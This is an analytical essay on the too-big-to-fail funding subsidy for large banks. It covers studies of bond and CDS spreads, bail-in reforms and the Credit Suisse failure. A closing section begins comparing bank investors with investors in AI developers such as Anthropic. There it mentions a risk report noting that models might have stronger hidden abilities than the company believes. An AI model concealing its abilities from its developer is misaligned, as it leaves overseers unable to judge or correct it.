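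Kenichi Ueda and Beatrice Weder di Mauro (2013) applied this method to about 800 banks in many countries. They estimated an average advantage of 60 basis points at the end of 2007 and 80 at the end of 2009. The IMF used a similar method for only the largest banks and got lower figures. This surprised Siegert and Willison, because those banks should have had the most support.

Both studies converted ratings into yields using averages over many years, whereas Joseph Noss and Rhiannon Sowerbutts (2012) used each year's yields. Their method implies an advantage of 630 basis points for four big British banks in 2009, when two of the four were already receiving explicit state support. Long-run averages understate how much a better rating is worth in a panic. However, yields from a single crisis year also reflect investors' general fear of risk.

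The agencies may also misjudge how likely a rescue is, and they often respond slowly to changes in policy. But a mistaken rating can lower a bank's borrowing costs if investors believe it.

### Predicting spreads without support

The IMF also compared share prices with the prices of credit default swaps (CDS), much as Falasconi did with share options. It assumed that shareholders lose everything in a default, and used share prices to estimate the chance of default. From this it calculated a fair CDS price without state support, then subtracted the actual price. For example, if share prices imply a 1% chance of default and creditors would lose 60%, the fair CDS price is 60 basis points. If the actual price is 40 basis points, the guarantee is worth an estimated 20.

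For large banks in advanced economies, this gap averaged about 30 basis points from 2005 to 2013 and reached about 60 in 2009. The IMF notes that these figures may be too low because governments partly bailed out shareholders in US banks, Lloyds and Royal Bank of Scotland. Siegert and Willison think the direction of the error is unclear, because a guarantee can also affect share price volatility, one of the model's inputs.

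The method also attributes any difference in how the share and CDS markets price risk to the guarantee. Using a similar approach, Frederic Schweikhard and Zoe Tsesmelidakis (2012) estimated that the advantage during the crisis was between 10 and 350 basis points, depending on the specification. GAO left option-pricing studies out of its literature review because, in its view, they assume that an advantage exists and estimate only its size.

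Bryan Kelly, Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2012) looked for the guarantee in the options market. Investors can insure against a crash in bank shares by buying put options on each bank or on an index of the whole financial sector. If they expect a government to let a single bank fail but step in when the whole sector is collapsing, they should pay relatively little for insurance on the index. Acharya and colleagues report that the three economists found evidence of such a collective guarantee, and that larger institutions benefited more from it. If so, investors expected rescues to help shareholders as well, contrary to what the IMF's model assumes.

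### The estimates side by side

The table gives estimates for large banks or financial firms. The IMF figures are as Siegert and Willison summarize them.

| Method | Study | Place and period | Advantage in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of large and small firms | Acharya and colleagues | US, 1990–2012 | About 30 |
| Bonds of large and small banks | GAO | US, 2008–09 | Positive in all 42 models |
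| Bonds of large and small banks | GAO | US, 2011–13 | Negative in more than half of the models |
| Rating uplift | IMF | US, before the crisis | 5 |
| Rating uplift | IMF | US, around 2010 | 30 |
| Rating uplift | IMF | Euro area, before the crisis | 20 |
| Rating uplift | IMF | Euro area, around 2010 | 80 |
| Share prices and CDS | IMF | US and euro area, before the crisis | 5–10 |
| Share prices and CDS | IMF | US, 2009 | 90 |
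| Share prices and CDS | IMF | Euro area, 2009 | 45 |

A small difference in borrowing rates is worth a lot of money to a bank with large debts. The IMF valued the subsidy to global systemically important banks in 2011–12 at $15–70 billion in the United States and up to $90–300 billion in the euro area.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of large banks' advantage may come from their size itself rather than from expected rescues. A large bank can spread its loans over more regions and industries, and the cost of its computer systems over more customers. Joseph Hughes and Loretta Mester (2013) found sizable economies of scale even after allowing for the subsidy, but Richard Davies and Belinda Tracey (2014) found that these disappeared once they allowed for it.

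João Santos (2014) found that the five largest US banks paid 41 basis points less to borrow than smaller banks between 1985 and 2009, but that large non-financial firms had an even bigger advantage over smaller ones. Comparing banks with other industries is useful only if the firms are similarly risky, however. Among firms with the same credit rating, the advantage of size was greater for banks than for non-financial firms, by 16 basis points for those rated A and 92 for those rated AA.

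Investors may also accept lower yields on large banks' bonds because they are easier to sell. Acharya and colleagues found that large financial firms' bonds were more liquid than those of smaller financial firms, but not significantly more liquid than those of large non-financial firms. Their main results also held after controlling for liquidity, so liquidity probably does not explain most of the funding advantage in their data.

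Researchers also have to decide which banks investors thought too big to fail. GAO found that studies set the minimum size anywhere from $50 billion to $500 billion in assets. If the comparison group includes banks that investors expect the state to rescue, the estimated subsidy will be too small.

Some of the lowest estimates come from banks. Michel Araten and Christopher Turner (2012), researchers at JPMorgan Chase, estimated that the largest US banks had a funding advantage of only 9 basis points between 2002 and 2011. This estimate averages many kinds of funding, including some secured loans whose lenders had little reason to care whether a bank would be rescued. Excluding two types of short-term funding raised the estimate to 15 basis points.

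The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. If the funding advantage is 10 basis points in each of nine years and 210 in the tenth, the average is 30, which describes none of those years well. A guarantee is worth most when failure seems likely. GAO's models suggest that if credit risk in 2010–13 had stayed as high as in the crisis, large banks might still have borrowed more cheaply than small ones.

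Existing bondholders also receive part of the benefit in a crisis. A bank that issued a ten-year bond in 2006 pays the same interest in 2009, even if the prospect of rescue has become far more valuable, so the gain goes to whoever holds the bond. Multiplying the 2009 advantage by all of a bank's debt therefore overstates how much interest the bank saved that year. Zoe Tsesmelidakis and Robert Merton (2012) estimated that shareholders captured only about a third of the subsidy during the crisis.

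### Cheap debt and lost risk sensitivity

For market discipline, the average discount matters less than how much more a bank pays when it takes more risk. A subsidy that looks small can still remove most of the penalty for taking that risk. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of debt and a 0.1% chance of default in a calm year. Its creditors would lose 60% in a default without a rescue, but they think a rescue is 90% likely. The prospect of rescue saves the bank $540 million a year, which is modest for a bank of that size.

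If its managers then adopt a strategy that raises the chance of default to 1%, lenders charge only $540 million more a year, instead of the $5.4 billion more they would charge if no rescue were possible.

A fixed discount would do less harm to discipline. A bank that always paid 30 basis points too little for its funding would have an unfair advantage over smaller competitors, but lenders would still charge it in full for any extra risk. Its shareholders might even become more cautious, because they would lose the discount, along with the bank's franchise value, if it failed.

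Acharya and colleagues therefore also measured how spreads varied with risk. The table shows how much a firm's spread fell when its distance to default (higher is safer) rose by one standard deviation.

| | Mid-sized firms (50th–60th percentile) | Largest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms | 105 basis points | 21 basis points |
| Non-financial firms | 56 basis points | 49 basis points |

Size made little difference to how lenders priced risk among non-financial firms. Among financial firms, becoming safer reduced the largest firms' spreads by only a fifth as much as it reduced those of mid-sized firms. This comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because mid-sized firms' spreads were the most sensitive to risk of any size group, but the largest firms' spreads were less sensitive than those of every other group reported.

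Credit ratings provide similar evidence. The agency Fitch gives each firm two ratings, one that allows for support and one for the firm's own strength. When the researchers included both, spreads varied with the first but not the second.

### What happened around the rescues

If expectations of rescue explain these results, spreads should move when those expectations change. Acharya and colleagues compared bond spreads in the five trading days before each of several events with spreads on the day of the event and the five days after.

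| Event in 2008 | Change in the largest firms' spreads relative to other financial firms' | Risk sensitivity at the largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue of Bear Stearns, March | −115 basis points | Fell |
| Lehman's bankruptcy, September | +100 basis points | Rose |
| House of Representatives passes the bank rescue program, October 3 | −106 basis points | Fell |
| Treasury announces $250 billion of capital injections, October 14 | −93 basis points | No clear change |

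All four changes in spreads are in the direction the rescue explanation predicts, and using non-financial firms as controls gave similar results. But the events also changed how likely the firms were to need a rescue. Lehman's failure weakened other large institutions, and new capital made banks safer. Acharya and colleagues got similar results after controlling for firms' declared exposure to Lehman, but that control cannot capture a general loss of confidence. The events were also close together, and the government rescued the creditors of AIG, an insurer, the day after Lehman failed. The event study is therefore better evidence that investors priced in the chance of a rescue than of how much a rescue was worth.

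### Did the largest firms take more risk?

Acharya and colleagues also tested whether firms reduced their leverage when their assets became riskier, as they might under pressure from investors. Their estimates imply that when the volatility of a firm's assets rose by 5 percentage points, most financial firms cut debt by about 1% of the market value of their assets, while the largest firms increased it by about half a percent.

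This comes closer to evidence of influence than bond prices do, but it is weaker than the pricing results. Large non-financial firms also responded less than smaller ones, and the additional reduction in response at large financial firms was not statistically significant. The researchers derived both asset values and volatility from the same share-price model, which could create part of the relationship.

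They then estimated a fair price for insuring each firm's debts. When asset volatility rose, that price increased about four times as much at the largest financial firms as at other financial firms. The largest firms were therefore better able to shift risk onto the public, but the difference was only marginally significant when the researchers used non-financial firms as controls.

Gara Afonso, João Santos and James Traina (2014) found that between 2007 and 2013, banks with a larger rating uplift later had more impaired loans, according to Siegert and Willison. For the average bank, expected support raised the ratio of non-performing loans by up to 8%. This suggests that banks used cheap funding to take more risk, but rating agencies may also have expected governments to support banks whose loans were already going bad.

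### Protection from being broken up

Roe argues that the subsidy also weakens shareholders' power over managers. When an industrial company grows too large to run well, an investor can buy its shares, break it up and profit from selling the parts. The board can resist with a "poison pill", which makes the purchase unprofitable by diluting the buyer's stake. In Roe's view, the subsidy has a similar effect because a bank that breaks up may lose its cheap funding.

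Suppose a bank would earn $2 a share without the subsidy but earns $3 with it, and its shares trade at $30. An investor thinks that splitting the bank into separate, better-run businesses could add $1 a share to earnings. If the new businesses are too small to expect a rescue, they lose the $1 subsidy and still earn $3. The investor has improved the business but made no money, even before paying the premium that a takeover usually requires.

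Unlike an ordinary poison pill, the subsidy also discourages people inside the bank from buying parts of it. A division's managers who want to buy the division must borrow at unsubsidized rates, so they may bid less than it is worth to the bank, in which case the board rejects the offer as too low. This can happen even if nobody is aware of the subsidy, and directors may sincerely believe that their bank borrows cheaply because they run it well.

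A small discount on borrowing is valuable to a bank's shareholders because the bank has much more debt than equity. In Roe's example, a bank with 90 of debt and 10 of equity needs to earn 2 a year to satisfy its shareholders. If expected government support lowers its interest rate by one percentage point, it saves 0.9 a year, or 45% of that profit. Roe calculates from published estimates that the subsidy was worth roughly 15% to 50% of large banks' profits.

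The strength of this argument depends on which estimate is right. At 15 basis points, the IMF's approximate figure for the United States in 2013, the same bank saves only about 0.14, or 7% of its profit. A badly run bank could then gain more from a breakup than it would lose in subsidy. Roe also acknowledges that hostile takeovers are rare and that regulation makes them harder in banking, so large banks might have avoided being broken up even without the subsidy.

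Mergers offer some indirect evidence that banks value being too big to fail. Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani found that between 1991 and 2004, US banks paid about $15.3 billion in extra premiums for acquisitions that took them past $100 billion in assets. They may have paid some of that for efficiency or market power, but if even part of it was for the prospect of rescue, their shareholders had a reason to oppose making the banks smaller later.

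## Did creditors of large banks begin to price risk after 2008?

In 2008, governments let Lehman fail but protected the creditors of most other large banks, so lenders could have expected either losses or a rescue the next time a large bank failed. Over the next few years, legislators tried to resolve this uncertainty by giving officials a way to impose losses on a large bank's creditors without shutting the bank.

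### What the reforms changed for creditors

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act gave US officials an alternative to rescuing a large failing financial firm or letting it go through a chaotic bankruptcy. The FDIC can take over the failing parent company, and for one business day the company's trading partners may not use the takeover as grounds for cancelling derivatives. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the firm running, but it must recover the money from the firm's assets or, if those fall short, from other large financial firms.

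The FDIC's plan for using this power is called "single point of entry". As Acharya and colleagues explain in a 2022 version of their paper, the FDIC would take over only the holding company and move its businesses into a new bridge company, so that the subsidiaries could stay open. The losses would fall on the holding company's shareholders and bondholders. Writing down bondholders' claims or converting them into shares is called a bail-in. Here is how it would work for a hypothetical bank that loses 8:

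| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Deposits and day-to-day debts | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Loss-absorbing bonds | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Equity | 6 | −2 | 8 |

The bondholders give up claims of 10 for shares worth 8, so they lose 2. Depositors and trading partners lose nothing and have no reason to run, as long as they believe the figure of 92.

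A bail-in works only if the bank has enough of these bonds. Since 2022, international standards have required most global systemically important banks (GSIBs) to have equity and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets. Dodd-Frank also requires large US banks to write "living wills", plans for how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy without wide damage. In April 2016 regulators found that the plans of five of the eight largest banks were not credible.

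Europe's equivalent is the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive (BRRD), whose bail-in rules took full effect in January 2016. Shareholders and creditors must normally absorb losses of at least 8% of a bank's total liabilities before officials can draw on a fund financed by the industry.

European banks also issue contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, which absorb losses before a bank reaches resolution. They convert into shares or are written down if the bank's equity falls below a set share of its risk-weighted assets, often 5.125% or 7%, or if the supervisor judges the bank no longer viable. The most common type, called Additional Tier 1 (AT1), has no fixed maturity, and the bank can skip interest payments. Holders therefore have more reason than ordinary subordinated bondholders to watch a bank's condition, but they can't demand their money back.

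Critics doubted that these reforms would end rescues. Acharya and colleagues report the argument that a public list of systemically important firms tells investors which ones the state will save. Some firms' shares rose when regulators put them on such a list, but the insurer MetLife sued to get off it, and General Electric shrank to avoid it. The FDIC also has wide discretion over how it treats creditors, so bondholders cannot be sure that it would make them bear losses.

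### Bank debt became dearer as banks became safer

Lenders have charged large banks more since the crisis. The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest US banks, reports that CDS protection on a US GSIB's debt cost roughly 0.25% a year in 2007 and 1% in 2022. Those banks' capital has meanwhile grown from $297 billion to $997 billion. The Forum reasons that default cannot have become more likely with this extra capital, so investors must expect larger losses if a bank defaults because they expect less help from the government.

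That conclusion doesn't follow from these figures alone. A spread reflects what lenders believe about the risk of default, and in early 2007 they thought it was tiny. If the crisis taught them otherwise, spreads could have stayed higher even with no change in the expected chance of a rescue. GAO's *Ending too big to fail* (2016) had a similar problem, because its models could not show whether large banks had lost their funding advantage because investors had changed their minds about the banks' safety or about bailouts.

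### How Berndt, Duffie and Zhu estimated the chance of rescue

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) compares spreads at equal insolvency risk to test whether creditors of large banks began to price risk after 2008. The method is easiest to follow in slides from an earlier version (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2019).

The model first calculates each firm's distance to default. The prospect of a rescue affects this calculation because cheaper debt makes a bank's shares more valuable, so the model repeats it for a range of rescue probabilities. It then estimates how CDS spreads vary with the distance to default, allowing for changes over time in the compensation investors want for bearing default risk. In the model, if a big bank's spread is higher after Lehman than before it at the same distance to default, creditors expect to lose more in an insolvency because a rescue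 has become less likely.

The published paper finds that US GSIBs paid roughly 170% more for wholesale debt (money borrowed from sources other than ordinary depositors) after the crisis than before it, holding insolvency risk constant. A bank that would have paid 30 basis points before the crisis would have paid about 81 afterwards.

The estimated chance that the government would rescue an insolvent GSIB changed a great deal between versions of the study. In 2020 Duffie reported that the data were consistent with a fall from 65% before Lehman's failure to about 20% in the decade after it. In the published version, Duffie and his co-authors put the chance at about 95% before the crisis. Afterwards it dropped to around 90% and eventually to as low as 80%, with an average of roughly 87%.

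The two sets of figures rest on much the same evidence, although they seem to contradict each other. Nobody knows how much the creditors of a giant bank would lose without a rescue, so the 2019 version could not estimate both probabilities. It assumed the probability for the years after the crisis and estimated the probability for the years before. The last column of the table, calculated from those estimates, shows how much the expected loss in an insolvency rose.

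| Assumed chance of rescue after the crisis | Estimated chance before the crisis | Expected loss after, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 63% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 56% | 2.0 |
| 0% | 49% | 2.0 |

Creditors' expected loss roughly doubled under each of the researchers' assumptions. The data provide good evidence about that ratio but little about the level of either probability. The slides' standard error of 0.01 for the 63% estimate is misleadingly small because it was calculated as if the assumed 20% were known.

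The biggest weakness of the 2019 method is its assumption that the premium for big banks' default risk changes only in proportion to the premium for other companies. If investors learned from the crisis that banks in particular can collapse suddenly, and share prices and volatility do not capture that risk, the change in their beliefs would appear in the results as a lower chance of rescue. According to the published paper, the result holds after allowing for changes in insolvency risk premiums, but investors' beliefs about rare collapses are hard to separate from their beliefs about bailouts.

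### A second model of the same spreads

Falasconi also applies his comparison of share options with CDS prices to the years after the crisis. The method assumes that a large bank's shares stay above some floor unless the bank defaults, in which case they collapse to near zero. An option to sell the shares at a price below that floor then pays out only in a default. If an option to sell a share at $5 within a year costs 10 cents, the chance of default is about 2%, ignoring interest. If a CDS on the same bank costs 20 basis points, creditors expect to lose about 10% in a default.

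For the median bank, this expected loss averaged about 11% from 2000 to 2007 and about 21% from 2010 to 2019. The change was concentrated among the GSIBs, whose creditors expected smaller losses than other banks' creditors before the crisis and larger ones after 2010. If a general problem in the CDS market had caused the rise, it should have appeared at other banks too.

A larger expected loss could still mean that banks' assets would fetch less in a liquidation. To separate this explanation from a lower chance of rescue, Falasconi built a model in which banks choose how much to borrow. In the model, worse assets raise both spreads and default risk, while a lower chance of rescue raises spreads but reduces default risk, because banks borrow less when debt costs more. After 2010, spreads stayed high while default risk fell back to its earlier level, so in the model a lower chance of rescue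 explains most of the change.

| Reason for the change in spreads after 2010 | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Lower expected chance of rescue | +28 |
| Weaker assets and other fundamentals | +18 |
| Tighter capital rules | −12 |
| Total | +34 |

In the model, the probability of a rescue is about 94% before 2008, falls to 75% around the time of Dodd-Frank, stays there through 2013 and then rises to about 85%. Falasconi thinks the reforms' credibility may have faded because officials took so long to finish them. Regulators described the single point of entry plan in 2013 but did not issue final joint guidance on large banks' resolution plans until 2024.

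The simple spread formula makes the estimates easier to compare. Suppose a bank's spread would be 60 basis points if nobody expected a rescue.

| Estimate | Chance of rescue before | Chance of rescue after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffie, 2020 | 65% | 20% | 21 | 48 |
| Berndt and colleagues, 2025 | 95% | 87% | 3 | 8 |
| Falasconi, just after Dodd-Frank | 94% | 75% | 4 | 15 |
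| Falasconi, by 2015 | 94% | 85% | 4 | 9 |

The published figures are close to Falasconi's, though the 2020 ones are not. In every row the spread at least doubles. A fall in the chance of a rescue from 95% to 87% multiplies the spread by slightly more than a fall from 65% to 20%, because the spread depends on the creditor's chance of being left without help. That chance rises from 5% to 13% in the first case and from 35% to 80% in the second.

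The high estimates of the chance of rescue are hard to reconcile with the simple formula. If that chance was 95% and creditors would otherwise lose 60%, a CDS price of 25 basis points in 2007 implies a default risk of about 8% a year, when hardly anyone seemed worried. That figure includes compensation for bearing risk, but it is still very high. Falasconi's 94% has a similar problem. Even if creditors would lose everything without a rescue, their expected loss would be at most 6%, but option and CDS prices imply about 11%. Part of the reason is that the model overstates how likely default was before the crisis. Both papers are much better evidence that the chance of rescue fell than of how high it was.

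Falasconi also considers, but rejects, the view that lenders simply learned from Lehman that banks can fail. The default risk implied by share options returned to its old level within a few years, while spreads stayed high. This is a reasonable argument against learning as the whole explanation. But banks had much more capital by then, so an unchanged default risk means that investors thought a given amount of capital offered less protection than they had before. Some of the 18 basis points that the model attributes to weaker fundamentals may therefore come from lenders correcting their earlier underestimate of the risk that banks fail.

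### Did spreads become more sensitive to risk?

Creditors price risk if they charge a bank more when it takes more risk, which a general rise in spreads does not establish. The most direct evidence comes from repeating the earlier comparison of large and small firms. Using bond data up to 2012, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2014) found no significant effect of the reforms on expectations of rescue. By 2022, with data up to 2020, they had reached a different conclusion. From 2012 on, spreads were about as sensitive to risk at the largest financial firms as at smaller financial firms and at large firms in other industries. The result held for several measures of risk, including Nagel and Purnanandam's corrected version of distance to default.

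The two versions are compatible. Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, but regulators took years to write the rules, so data ending in 2012 could show little of their effect. A bigger concern is that the 2022 paper found no significant difference between large and small firms, which does not establish that there is none. Few banks failed between 2012 and 2020, and a guarantee is hard to detect when few investors expect to need it.

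The Covid-19 pandemic was a short test of how creditors priced risk under stress. In March and April 2020, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced a series of support programs. Similar announcements in 2008 had cut the largest firms' spreads far more than those of other financial firms. Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the 2020 announcements cut the two groups' spreads.

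By contrast, Falasconi finds that over the same months the default risk implied by share options rose sharply while banks' CDS spreads rose only modestly, as one would expect if creditors were temporarily more confident of a rescue. Other industries did not show this pattern. Both findings could be right, because a comparison of large banks with small ones cannot detect a guarantee that investors think covers all banks.

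Hett and Schmidt (2017), in *Bank rescues and bailout expectations*, find that expectations of rescue peaked after the interventions that followed Lehman's failure, then returned to their pre-crisis level once work on Dodd-Frank began. Their test relies on governments treating debt and equity holders differently in a bailout, as they note in a working paper. When bad news makes a bank's shares fall, its bonds should fall a little as well, but they hardly move if bondholders expect to be rescued and shareholders do not. These results are less encouraging about the reforms than those of Berndt and colleagues and Falasconi, who find that expectations fell well below their pre-crisis level.

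The disagreement matters because a return to the 2006 level would mean that the reforms had only undone the effect of the bailouts. The test's data end several years earlier than those of Berndt and colleagues, and it relies on how closely bond and share prices move together, which may weaken for reasons unrelated to rescue. Still, its result is a reason not to treat the decline as settled.

*Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2021) studies the effect of living wills by comparing each bank that had to write one with a mix of banks that did not, weighted to match its earlier record. Living wills appear to have raised a bank's cost of capital by 22 basis points a year, or about a tenth of its total funding costs. Across all the banks, this amounts to $42 billion a year in lost subsidy. The effect was stronger at banks that already looked systemically important. There was no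 clear effect on deposits, most of which are insured.

The two groups of banks are hard to compare. The ten smallest banks that had to write living wills averaged about $90 billion in assets, and the ten largest that did not averaged about $30 billion, so no mix of the smaller banks closely resembles JPMorgan Chase. The large banks also faced new stress tests and capital rules in the same years, which may account for some of the increase. Most of it came from the cost of equity, which fits poorly with a policy aimed at creditors, though shareholders do lose some profit when their bank's debt becomes more expensive.

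In Europe, the timing of the bail-in rules allowed a cleaner comparison. Under the directive, a bond that matured before 2016 was safe from bail-in, while an otherwise identical bond from the same bank that matured later was not. Cutura (2020), in *Debt Holder Monitoring and Implicit Guarantees*, compared such bonds, which removes most differences in issuer risk. The paper finds that the exposed bonds yielded 10 basis points more, and that weak capital was the main reason for a larger premium. Market discipline requires such a link between yields and capital, though the premium was small.

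European investors may have become less concerned about bail-ins by 2016. Berndt and colleagues cite work by Richard Neuberg and three co-authors in which the CDS-implied price of protection against a bail-in of senior debt rose in 2014 and fell back in 2016. Authorities then gave investors mixed signals in June 2017. European authorities wiped out the shareholders and subordinated bondholders of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sold it to Santander for one euro. Italy spent billions of euros of public money winding down two banks in the Veneto region, whose senior bondholders lost nothing.

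The Financial Stability Board (2021), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and that investors seemed to find them credible. The board had helped design the reforms it was assessing, and it acknowledged in its final report that gaps remained. According to Finadium, a trade publication, the evaluation also found that large banks' funding advantage had shrunk since 2012 but was still bigger than before the crisis.

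The subsidy from expected bailouts can grow even while creditors become less confident of a rescue. If investors would charge a bank 10 basis points for risk without any prospect of help, a 95% chance of rescue saves it 9.5. If they later take the risk more seriously and would charge 60 without that prospect, an 87% chance of rescue saves it about 52.

### Did banks respond?

Higher borrowing costs should have discouraged large banks from borrowing. Using a model, Falasconi estimates that their debt fell by about 3 percentage points of assets after 2010, and attributes about half of the fall to the lower chance of rescue and most of the rest to tighter regulation. Duffie also links the loss of subsidized funding to the end of the largest banks' rapid growth. According to Acharya and colleagues, large financial firms were no longer better than small ones at shifting risk onto taxpayers after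 Dodd-Frank.

These findings are more encouraging than most earlier evidence on whether creditors influence banks, but none of them isolates that influence. Regulators were raising capital requirements at the same time, and a bank that must hold more equity will borrow less whatever its lenders charge. The split between lenders' pressure and regulation comes from a model in which banks always respond to the price of debt, so it is an estimate of how large the effect of lenders' pressure would be if banks do respond.

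### Credit Suisse as a test

In *Twelve years after the financial crisis* (2021), Hellwig told the Financial Stability Board that too big to fail was still a problem. The gaps he saw included the handling of banks with important operations in several countries, funding for a bank during resolution, and politics. Credit Suisse had all three problems in 2023.

Credit Suisse, a Swiss GSIB, lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, collapsed. Its shares fell for most of the next two years, and its creditors also became nervous. The cost of five-year CDS protection on the bank rose from less than 60 basis points at the start of 2022 to about 250 by the end of September. In October rumors about its solvency spread on social media, and customers withdrew CHF 138 billion in three months, more than a third of its deposits.

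Credit Suisse's creditors noticed the trouble months before the bank failed and well before most depositors left. In October 2022 its managers responded by announcing that they would shrink the investment bank and raise CHF 4 billion from shareholders. But in November the bank had to offer about 9% interest to sell $2 billion of bonds, and few ordinary banking activities are profitable when funded at that rate. By the time investors charged enough to force a change of strategy, the high rates also made the new strategy harder to carry out.

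On March 15, 2023, five days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more. The shares fell by 24% that day, and one-year credit default swaps on the bank became more expensive than five-year ones, a sign that investors feared a default soon. That evening, the Swiss authorities stated that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. On March 19, they announced its sale to UBS.

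| Who had a claim on Credit Suisse | What they got |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion |
| Holders of AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16 billion | Nothing |
| Holders of more than CHF 50 billion of bonds designed for bail-in | Their full claim, now on UBS |
| Depositors | Their full claim, now on UBS |

The Swiss National Bank provided CHF 168 billion in emergency loans, some with a government guarantee, and the government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. UBS gave up that protection in August 2023, and taxpayers lost nothing.

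Switzerland had a bail-in plan for Credit Suisse but did not use it, because officials feared that imposing losses on bondholders in many countries during a banking panic would spread the panic. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever* argues that rules for failing banks should work in a panic, since that is when large banks are likely to fail. In an October 2023 review, the Financial Stability Board judged that the bail-in plan could have worked but pointed to unsolved problems, including US securities law, which can complicate converting bonds held by American investors into shares.

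The outcome is hard to describe with a single probability of rescue, because AT1 holders lost everything while senior bondholders, whom the reforms were supposed to put at risk, lost nothing. Investors in AT1 bonds therefore have good reason to monitor banks. Investors who had bought the 9% bonds in November did very well. A lender deciding in 2024 how carefully to study a large bank could reasonably have concluded that its senior debt was safer than the law suggests. The main estimates cannot show whether lenders reached that conclusion, because the study by Berndt and colleagues ends in 2022 and Falasconi plots the chance of rescue only to 2015.

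Shareholders kept some value while AT1 holders lost everything, which reversed the usual order of losses and upset many investors. The prices of other European banks' AT1 bonds fell sharply the next day, until European and British authorities said that shareholders would take losses first in their jurisdictions. The Swiss contracts did allow a complete write-down if the bank needed extraordinary government support to survive, so careful readers knew of the risk.

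In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the CHF 16 billion write-down had been unlawful. It found that Credit Suisse had enough capital at the time, that the emergency loans did not trigger the contract's write-down clause, and that the emergency decree the regulator had also relied on lacked a proper constitutional basis. The court did not order repayment at that stage, and both the regulator and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. The ruling matters for market discipline because CoCo holders are supposed to monitor a bank to avoid losing money if it fails, and the court found, more than two years after the write-down, that officials had no right to impose that loss.

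### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

Since Credit Suisse failed, Switzerland has concentrated on bank capital. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the regulator had let Credit Suisse's parent bank value its foreign subsidiaries generously, which made its capital look stronger than it was. In June 2025 the government proposed requiring UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with the parent bank's own capital, and estimated that UBS would need about $26 billion more. UBS objected that this would put it at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. The added capital would absorb more of any fall in the subsidiaries' value before the parent's bondholders took losses.

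US regulators, by contrast, relaxed a leverage rule for the eight largest banking groups in November 2025, with effect from April 2026. These groups had needed capital of at least 5% of their total exposures, however safe those were, and now need 3% plus half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance. Regulators argued that the old rule discouraged banks from holding safe assets such as Treasury bonds. Other capital requirements limit how much equity the parent companies can pay out as a result, but the change also lowered the minimum long-term debt that they must have available for a bail-in.

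Reforms elsewhere mostly concerned smaller banks. A British law passed in May 2025 lets the Bank of England recapitalize a failing small bank with money raised from the industry. The following month, EU negotiators agreed to let deposit guarantee funds help pay for the resolution of small and medium-sized banks, which would otherwise struggle to meet the 8% threshold. Both measures provide outside money because such banks have too few bondholders to absorb the losses and get most of their funding from depositors, whom governments are reluctant to bail in.

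## How much does the bank record say about investors in AI developers?

Several writers have compared AI developers with banks, mostly to argue about bailouts and supervision. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between them, while Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks AI companies may be heading toward a bailout as the banks did. These arguments don't establish whether investors would restrain a developer's risk-taking, so we have to infer an answer from the bank studies. How far the inference holds depends on whether AI investors can see the risk, expect to bear the loss, have a way to act, and face managers who respond.

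### How investors fund AI developers in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing ones.

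In June 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed confidential paperwork for a listing. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had not decided when to list and said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Google develops its Gemini models inside a much larger business, so its shareholders cannot fund or abandon the AI work separately.

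Debt plays a much smaller part at Anthropic than at a bank. Its largest fixed obligations are for computing: it must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however little of the capacity it uses. If those commitments counted as debt and its market value as equity, Anthropic's leverage ratio would be only about 1.15. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, puts its computing deals at $500 billion, which would raise the ratio to 1.33. Large US banks had ratios of 16 to 22 before the crisis. Those ratios used accounting values, whereas Anthropic's market value depends on hopes of future profit. But even if its shares lost nine-tenths of their value, the higher ratio would rise to only a little over 4.

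Amazon also holds Anthropic notes that it can convert into shares under certain conditions. If fully converted, they would have been worth roughly $128 billion at the listing price. Amazon has so much to gain from a rising share price that it probably thinks like a shareholder, even though it is a lender.

The studies of bond spreads and deposits therefore apply directly to few investors in AI developers. The studies of bank shareholders are more relevant, but they are less encouraging because shareholders often prefer more risk than creditors do.

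### What can outsiders see?

Anyone who read Silicon Valley Bank's accounts could find the losses on its bonds. Anthropic's prospectus gives investors similar detail about the company's finances, but investors learn much less about the dangers of its models. Anthropic publishes its *Risk Report* (2026) only in redacted form, and the report lists as one of its own limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

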